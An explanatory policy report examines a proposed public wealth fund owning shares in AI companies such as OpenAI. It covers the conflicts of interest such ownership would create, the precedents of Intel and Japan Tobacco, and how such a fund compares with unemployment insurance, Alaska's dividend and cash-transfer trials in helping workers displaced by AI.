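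The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the 2008–2009 financial crisis in return for a stake of about 60%, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to OPB. It acquired the stake through the rescue, so the case isn't evidence that owning shares makes a government more likely to rescue a company. The government feared losing an industry and its jobs, which would also be the main reason to rescue a large AI company.

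If OpenAI collapsed from its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would lose $62.5 billion, or $183 per American. That would be a weak reason to spend hundreds of billions on a rescue. A fund that owned half of every large AI company would be much harder to abandon in a crash, especially once families relied on the payments. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to save an insolvent company, but it doesn't stop Congress from using other money.

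#### Foreign customers

Businesses and governments abroad may hesitate to buy AI from companies that the American government partly owns. Quartz calls this the "Huawei problem in reverse". The United States has restricted Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, partly because it doubts that the company can act independently of China's government. Foreign governments could have the same doubt about OpenAI if American officials voted on who sits on its board.

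When Intel signed its deal, it warned investors that the government's stake might expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. It had earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. A donation would at least avoid the subsidy problem, because the donor would receive no public money in return.

Foreign customers already have reasons to worry. American courts can order a company to hand over data it stores abroad, and this summer export controls forced Anthropic to disable two of its models even though the government owned none of its shares. A small non-voting stake would add little to these powers, although a competitor could still cite it in a sales pitch.

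### How Washington has treated Intel

Intel is the best test so far of how the US government behaves after it buys a stake in a technology company. The evidence suggests that officials have helped Intel find customers, but there is much less evidence that they have relaxed any rules for it.

The best-documented case involves Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. In August 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was lobbying the administration to drop a planned 100% tariff on imported chips, and Trump and Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Apple got its exemption after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, and almost a year later Trump announced that Apple would start using Intel-made chips. Nvidia and SpaceX have also signed deals with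 Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

Hall, in *WSJ*, concludes that the administration essentially made an Intel deal the key to the exemption. That goes further than the passage Hall quotes from the investigation, in which Trump and Lutnick only "brought up" Intel during the talks. The dates also make it less clear that ownership caused the pressure. Cook visited the White House on 6 August, and the government agreed to take its stake on 22 August, so officials may have been promoting Intel before the government owned any of it. They had wanted more chip factories in the United States for years.

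Reuters' *Intel CEO sought help from Nadella and Huang before meeting Trump* cites a person familiar with the administration, who said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick previously had no vested interest in phone calls about Intel's manufacturing but now had an incentive to take them. Foreign chipmakers with American factories feared that officials would steer customers towards Intel. A Commerce official replied that the government's stake gave Intel "a shot at success but not a leg up", in the report's paraphrase, and that Lutnick talks to everyone.

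Officials haven't been able to secure every customer for Intel. Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company soon after the government did, but didn't promise to use its factories. According to Reuters, Nvidia had tested Intel's newest manufacturing process and then stopped.

Lincicome also found possible favouritism towards other companies. Three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, a defence company, the administration and Lockheed Martin gave it two large agreements for missile motors. The Pentagon might have needed the motors anyway, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the investment influenced the decision.

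The government has about 433 million Intel shares under the deal, so each dollar change in the share price changes the value of its stake by about $433 million. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the shares at about $61 billion at their June peak and $24 billion in early November. Since August 2026 the government has been free to sell most of its shares through public offerings. Lincicome thinks it is unlikely to do so because private investors would then leave too.

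Court papers from a shareholder lawsuit have also raised doubts about how freely Intel agreed to the deal. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing Intel's directors and the Commerce Department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). A judge will hear the case on 10 December (Stan, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, 2026). AI companies also need government decisions on exports and model releases, so a donation they called voluntary might not be entirely voluntary either.

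Intel's experience makes it harder to believe that a government would treat an AI company it partly owned like any other, but it doesn't show what would happen with AI safety rules. Intel mostly needs customers and subsidies, whereas OpenAI needs permission to release its models widely. Helping a company win orders is also easier to defend in public than ignoring a danger.

### Do taxes already create the same conflict?

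The government already collects 21% of companies' taxable profits, so it loses money whenever a rule makes an AI company less profitable. Suppose the government blocks a model and OpenAI's value falls by 10%, from $1.25 trillion to $1.125 trillion. Investors lose $125 billion of expected after-tax profits, which is about $158 billion before tax. The government would have collected 21% of that, or about $33 billion.

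| Government's stake | Lost tax | Lost value of shares | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $33 billion | $0 | $33 billion |
| **5%** | $33 billion | $6 billion | $39 billion |
| **50%** | $33 billion | $63 billion | $96 billion |

A 5% stake would increase the government's loss by about a fifth, while a 50% stake would almost triple it. These figures assume that OpenAI would eventually pay the full 21% corporate tax rate. If it paid less, the stake would make a bigger difference.

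A fund that owned only OpenAI shares would give the government a reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors, which the corporate tax doesn't. If OpenAI's customers moved to Google, the government would lose tax from OpenAI but collect more from Google, while the fund would lose money. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove most of this bias, and so would selling the donated shares and buying a broad index.

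Governments also regulate products that bring in a lot of tax. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which opposes the gift, concedes that Britain has promoted electric cars despite its revenue from fossil fuels and that governments tightly control cigarettes while taxing them. These examples show that a financial interest doesn't always determine policy. But a cigarette tax can raise money and reduce smoking at the same time, so revenue and health conflict less than they would if the government owned the manufacturer.

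Japan is a closer comparison. The law requires its finance ministry to hold more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and a 2018 law on indoor smoking exempted many small restaurants and bars. Restaurant owners and tobacco farmers also lobbied for weak rules, so the stake wasn't the only cause. The tobacco argument is fairly convincing for a 5% stake but much less convincing for a 50% stake.

#### Could votes strengthen democratic control?

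Supporters of public ownership argue that it could make companies answer to voters. Elizabeth Wilkins, who heads the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, and Todd Tucker, a political scientist there, make this case in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They point out that voters don't elect OpenAI's board or choose whether a chatbot should favor accuracy over keeping people engaged. Public directors could raise such questions before the company made a decision. Wilkins and Tucker consider this a stronger reason for Sanders's fund than the money.

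One of their examples is U.S. Steel, in which the government holds a "golden share". They praise the administration for forcing the company to reopen a unionised plant in Illinois. Lincicome says officials used the golden share to keep an "antiquated" Illinois plant running, and counts this as political interference. Both accounts show that special voting powers can change what a company does, but whether the change is an improvement depends on who is in office and what they want.

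Norway is another disputed example. Wilkins and Tucker note that its fund has used its votes to limit executives' pay and that the government has told it to push companies towards net-zero emissions by 2050. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that Norway's oil holdings have held back its climate policy. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator.) Neither side's example applies well to an American AI fund, which would own large stakes in companies that the US government itself regulates. Norway's fund owns small stakes in foreign companies that other governments mostly regulate.

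The democratic argument requires voting shares and becomes stronger as the stake grows, but so does the financial conflict. Sanders's bill partly addresses this by requiring its directors to put public safety ahead of profit, but Congress would still have a fund whose payments depended on the companies' value. Wilkins and Tucker acknowledge that a bad administration could misuse the votes, for example to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to oversee the votes as it oversees regulation, which would help only if Congress were willing to challenge the president.

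Voting power could also be a clumsy way to regulate a whole industry. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that public directors with the same goals could coordinate companies that should compete. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' behaviour. If a new kind of model were dangerous, the commission's most useful step might be to make every company delay it, but a court could decide that this broke the ban. A safety law could openly impose the same delay on every company, including those in which the fund owned no shares.

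Nathan Sanders and Schneier would separate the two goals. They would raise money for the public by taxing AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use. To influence the technology, they would have governments build AI models that compete with private ones, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. They admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance. It may therefore put little pressure on those companies, and a government would still need safety rules for them.

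## Would the fund protect people who lose work to AI?

At any size proposed so far, the Public Wealth Fund would do little for people who lose their jobs. A citizen dividend gives everyone the same amount each year, which leaves little for each person who needs a new income. Someone who has just lost a job needs much more money, quickly and for a limited time. Replacing lost wages is therefore a different aim from sharing the gains of AI, though the debate over AI often treats them as one.

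Alaska pays both unemployment benefits and a dividend from its oil wealth. In the year to June 2026, it paid $59.7 million in unemployment benefits to 17,288 people, or about $3,450 each, according to the Alaska Department of Labor's *Unemployment Benefits*. It expected that autumn's $1,000 dividend to cost $685.3 million. If that money had been divided among the people who drew unemployment benefits, each would have received almost $40,000, but nearly everyone else would have received nothing from the state's oil wealth.

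OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of its April paper, describes the fund as a way for all citizens to share in growth and lists help for displaced workers as a separate idea. Public ownership of AI shares would not automatically help those workers. Schena sees no existing rule or programme that would direct the income to them, so Congress would have to create one.

### A lost wage and a citizen dividend

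The median full-time worker in the United States earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). That is about $64,000 a year, or $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. The table compares this wage with the yearly payments from three possible funds, each paying out 5% of its value. The last column shows how many people could get $500 a week all year if the fund paid only them.

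| Fund | Yearly payment to each American | Time the median worker needs to earn it | People who could get $500 a week instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5% of OpenAI** | $9 | 17 minutes | 120,000 |
| **5% of all large AI companies** | $102 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.3 million |
| **50% of all large AI companies** | $1,023 | 4 days | 13 million |

About 1.85 million people were receiving state unemployment benefits at the end of February 2026, according to the National Employment Law Project's *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*. A fund of the size in Senator Sanders's bill could therefore support several times as many unemployed people as the states do now, but only if Congress dropped the equal payment. A fund holding the 5% of OpenAI that Altman suggested would be too small to help the unemployed much, even if it paid nobody else.

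### Jobs could disappear before the fund can pay

Alaska usually pays its dividend around October, so someone who loses a job in November waits eleven months for the next one. Unemployment benefits normally start within a few weeks. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* concludes from a decade of trials that cash has its largest effects when people's lives are in transition and their income is unstable. The group campaigns for cash payments, but its conclusion is plausible. An equal payment every October would reach most people when they were not in that situation.

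A new fund would take much longer to pay its first dividend, because Congress would have to pass a law and the fund would have to wait until it could sell its shares. Even then, a 5% stake in OpenAI would probably have to grow for decades before it could pay everyone $100 a year.

The fund would therefore be most useful if it started long before AI replaced many jobs, but that is also when it would be hardest to enact. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of the ideas in OpenAI's paper politically implausible unless AI caused enough disruption to scramble American political coalitions. If that is right, Congress might not create the fund until workers needed one that had already been growing for decades. If the government then had to buy the shares, it would also pay more for them because the AI companies had already succeeded.

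### Does a yearly dividend make people work less?

Nearly every Alaskan has received a dividend since 1982, so researchers can't compare residents who get it with residents who don't. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead compared Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states. They chose the weights so that the mixture resembled Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in its employment rate, industries, education and age groups. For employment, the mixture consisted of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They then followed both until 2014.

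Over those years, Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than the mixture's, which is practically no difference. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, Jones and Marinescu ran 1,836 comparisons using every state and many starting years. About 94% produced a larger gap than Alaska's.

The share of Alaskans working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%, higher than in a similar mixture of states, and married women seem to account for much of the increase. Some people may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job when they would otherwise have had none. Bacher, Herrera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Jones & Marinescu (2022)*, repeated the analysis and found a smaller increase when they took more characteristics of the states into account. Their results didn't contradict the main conclusion about employment.

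That conclusion is imprecise, because the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point fall in employment to a 3.3-point rise. Jones and Marinescu suspect that two effects roughly cancelled out: some people worked less because they had more money, while others found work because Alaskans spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants. Using earlier research, they calculate that the first effect would lower employment by 1.7 points and the second would raise it by 1.0.

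A national fund might create fewer jobs through spending than Alaska's dividend does. Alaska's dividend brings in money from investments all over the world, whereas an American AI fund would get much of its wealth from other Americans, who would then have less to spend. Alaska is still a good guide to the effects of a payment of around $1,000 a year, because its dividend has usually been a little above that since 1996. But its experience shows little about how a payment would work during mass job loss, since Alaskans who wanted to work could generally find jobs.

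### The dividend and poverty

The evidence that Alaska's dividend reduces poverty is clearer. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20 to 40% since 1990, after correcting for official statistics that undercount the dividends children receive. The dividend has reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, as many as 15% of Alaska's children would live in poor families, instead of 10%.

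Saport (2017), in *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*, reports an earlier estimate by Berman and a colleague that the dividend lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015. Each resident got $2,072 that year, so a family of four got almost $8,300. The effect has weakened somewhat since 2000 because the dividend has not kept up with inflation.

A payment like this works best for people close to the poverty line. If a family of four is $3,000 below it, the payment of about $4,000 from Sanders's fund would lift the family over the line, but the $36 from 5% of OpenAI would make no noticeable difference. If the same family lost a $64,000 wage and had no other income, neither payment would keep it out of poverty.

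### Altman's trial of $1,000 a month

The best American evidence on larger payments comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit lab that Altman founded, according to The 19th (2024). Altman helped fund its trial, which ran from 2020 to 2023. Charities in and around Dallas and Chicago gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month. The researchers assigned people at random, so the extra $950 a month should explain any consistent difference between the groups.

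Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty line. Their average household income was about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment increased it by around 40%. The Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse reports that 58% of participants had a job when the trial began and 57% were parents.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, measured the effect on work using surveys, employers' reports to the states and time diaries in a phone app. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, they found that compared with the $50 group:

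- 4.1 percentage points fewer of the people who got $1,000 a month had a job
- they worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount
- they earned about $1,800 less a year, not counting the payments, which is a fall of around 5%
- their periods without a job lasted 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8

Participants used most of the extra time for leisure. They didn't find better jobs, even though they could afford to search for longer, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents. They became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so didn't clearly increase. They also reported greater well-being in the first year, but this disappeared in the second.

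The extra payments came to $11,400 a year. Other household income fell by about 28 cents for each extra dollar, or $3,200 a year, which left the household with $8,200 more than it would otherwise have had. These results offer little evidence that regular cash makes most people stop working or that it leads to better jobs.

OpenResearch's *Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* reports that participants' measured spending rose by at least $300 a month, mostly on housing, food and cars. The true increase was probably larger, because people often forget purchases when they answer surveys. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this and estimates that participants spent 38 to 50 cents of each dollar on things they used up quickly, such as food, and 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods. Their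 savings rose slightly, but so did their debts, so the payments did little to prepare them for a later job loss.

The trial paid $12,000 a year, about twelve times what Sanders's fund might pay and more than a thousand times what a 5% stake in OpenAI might pay. If people reduced their work in proportion to the payment, a $1,000 dividend would lower each person's yearly earnings by about $160, and a $9 dividend would lower them by a dollar or two. The fear that people will stop working is therefore a weak reason to oppose a small dividend.

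The trial took place under very different conditions from mass job loss. Wages for low-paid workers were rising fast, and participants knew the payments would end after three years. If jobs were scarce, it would also matter less that some people worked fewer hours, because others would gladly take their place. Marinescu, who co-wrote the Alaska study, similarly argues in *Resilient by Design* (2025) that the worry about discouraging work becomes less relevant if AI causes a lasting shortage of jobs.

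### Insurance, basic income and OpenAI's automatic safety nets

Unemployment insurance pays people part of their former wage while they look for another job. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference for people whose new job pays less. If a worker's pay falls from $64,000 to $44,000 a year and the insurance covers half of the difference, it pays $10,000 a year. A basic income gives everyone a regular payment, usually funded by taxes.

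| | Who gets paid | How soon | How much | In a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public Wealth Fund** | Every citizen, with or without a job | Perhaps yearly, after years of preparation | About $9 to $1,000 a year at current prices | Payments fall if share prices stay low |
| **Unemployment insurance** | People who lose a job and meet their state's rules | Usually within weeks | State averages include $305 a week in Tennessee and $731 in Washington | Total spending rises as more people claim |
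| **Wage insurance** | People whose new job pays less than the old one | After they start the new job | Part of the difference in pay | Helps little if nobody is hiring |
| **Tax-funded basic income** | Everyone, or every adult | Monthly, once the system exists | Congress decides | Payments can continue, but tax revenue falls |
| **OpenAI's automatic safety nets** | Workers affected by AI; the exact rules are open | When job losses cross a threshold | Open | Help expands, then ends as the job market recovers |

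The figures for Tennessee and Washington come from the U.S. Department of Labor, which gives an average of $503 a week for Texas. A Texan who drew that amount for 26 weeks would get about $13,100. Sanders's fund would take almost 13 years to pay the same person that much.

Unemployment insurance replaced only about 43% of people's earlier wages on average in 2022, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance (2023). Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Arkansas and Florida stop after 12, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*. Many freelancers don't qualify, and neither do graduates who never found a first job. A citizen dividend would reach all of these people, which is its main advantage over insurance.

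The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends fixing unemployment insurance before building anything new. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, and it doesn't require the government to predict which jobs AI will replace. Research on earlier automation supports this approach: Brollo (2024) found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas that adopted more of them, but reduced wages less where unemployment insurance was more generous. The insurance may have given people time to find work that suited them. Longer searches didn't produce better jobs in the OpenResearch trial, but that trial paid many people who hadn't lost a job.

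In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. The OpenResearch results partly support this, since people worked less, but the effect was moderate. Solon and Gramm also assume that there will be jobs to go back to.

A basic income could replace much more of a lost wage than a small dividend could, but giving $1,000 a month to each of the country's 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government now spends. A fund that pays out 5% of its value each year would need to hold about $65 trillion to cover that, more than nine times Sanders's estimate for his fund.

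#### OpenAI's own proposal for displaced workers

Of the proposals in OpenAI's paper, the package it calls "adaptive safety nets" would help people most after a job loss. OpenAI would first make sure that existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and food assistance could cope with many more people. It would then add temporary help. The Decoder lists more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash assistance and training vouchers, and OpenAI's summary also includes wage insurance. According to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* (2026), the extra help would start automatically once measures of job displacement crossed set limits and end as the labour market recovered, so Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law in every crisis.

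Whether the package works could depend on the thresholds for starting extra help, which OpenAI left for others to define. For example, extra help might begin when national unemployment reaches 6%. If AI eliminated half of all junior programming jobs, the national rate would hardly change, and the programmers who lost their jobs would get nothing extra. The government could set a separate threshold for each industry, but it would then have to decide which industry each worker belongs to and perhaps whether AI caused each job loss.

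The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to this part of the plan, which refers to "industry-specific displacement". It compares the wording with the strict eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-defunct federal programme for people who lost work because of foreign trade. It calls for better benefits for all unemployed workers, whether or not they can prove that they lost their jobs to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes a separate AI Displacement Insurance with income support and retraining. That programme would have the same problem if it had to establish the cause of each layoff. Searchlight's approach is simpler and fairer, since laid-off workers have the same bills whatever caused the layoff.

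Automatic help also needs a dependable source of money. Employers' payroll taxes finance unemployment insurance, so a large fall in employment would reduce the programme's income just as more people needed benefits. OpenAI warns of a similar problem for Social Security and other programmes that rely on taxes on work. A public fund could help because its income wouldn't come from wages. Congress could put part of the payout towards unemployment benefits, though this would leave less for the citizen dividend.

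### Does the fund tie people's welfare to a volatile industry?

Wilkins sees a danger in relying on the technology industry's booms and busts. That danger depends mainly on what happens to programmes such as unemployment insurance.

Suppose a crash halves the value of Sanders's fund and causes a Texan to lose her job. Her annual dividend eventually falls from about $1,000 to $500. If she can still draw the average unemployment benefit for 26 weeks, she receives $13,100, so the dividend cut matters much less. If Congress abolished unemployment insurance when it created the fund, she has only the $500 dividend. AI shares might instead rise as people lose work, but people shouldn't have to rely on that to pay their rent.

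Marinescu proposes a combination that avoids much of this risk. People who lose work to AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. A tax on the digital sector would also fund a small "Digital Dividend" for everyone, and the government could increase the dividend if jobs became scarce across the economy. The dividend could start small without leaving displaced workers unprotected, and it wouldn't depend directly on share prices. A public fund could also pay for such a dividend, but Congress couldn't increase the payments quickly without spending down the fund or adding tax money.

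The OpenAI Foundation makes a similar distinction between temporary help and permanent stakes. It has committed an initial $250 million to research, pilots and other work on AI's economic effects. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba write that help with job searches and easier access to unemployment insurance are not designed for a world in which much less income comes from wages. In that world, they argue, people would need lasting claims on economic growth, possibly through public wealth funds. This is the best argument for starting a fund now, even though the fund would do almost nothing for someone who loses a job next year.

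Congress could still use a growing dividend as an excuse to cut other help. It would also need to stop the dividend from reducing people's benefits. For the OpenResearch trial, Illinois passed a law that protected participants' food assistance, Medicaid and several other benefits, while Texas protected fewer programmes.

### People outside the United States

OpenAI sells its models around the world, but the fund it proposes would pay only American citizens. If AI took over the work of a call center in Manila that serves American customers, the employees there would get nothing from the fund, while an American with a secure job would get the full payment.

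OpenAI's paper focuses on the United States, though it says solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder. The Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* warns that countries with leading AI labs may capture a disproportionate share of the gains, while many other countries already have fragile safety nets. It proposes a global dividend.

If Sanders's fund divided its $350 billion a year among the world's 8.3 billion people, each would get only about $42, and the payout from 5% of OpenAI would be 38 cents each. But $42 is two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day, while Sanders's $1,000 payment is less than one week's pay for the median full-time American worker. The same money would therefore reduce much more hardship if it went to poor people abroad, though few members of Congress would vote to send it there.

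Other governments could set up their own funds. Schena says Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to include AI-focused funds in their long-term plans. A government with savings can buy AI shares on the stock market, as Norway does. Poorer countries have less to invest and little power to make an American company hand over shares, but they could tax the AI services it sells to their residents.

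The OpenAI Foundation could help without asking Congress, because its mission covers all of humanity. Siddarth and Zaremba plan to study how AI affects local economies and how it could benefit people in low- and middle-income countries. Their research could help governments prepare, but it isn't a promise to replace anyone's income.
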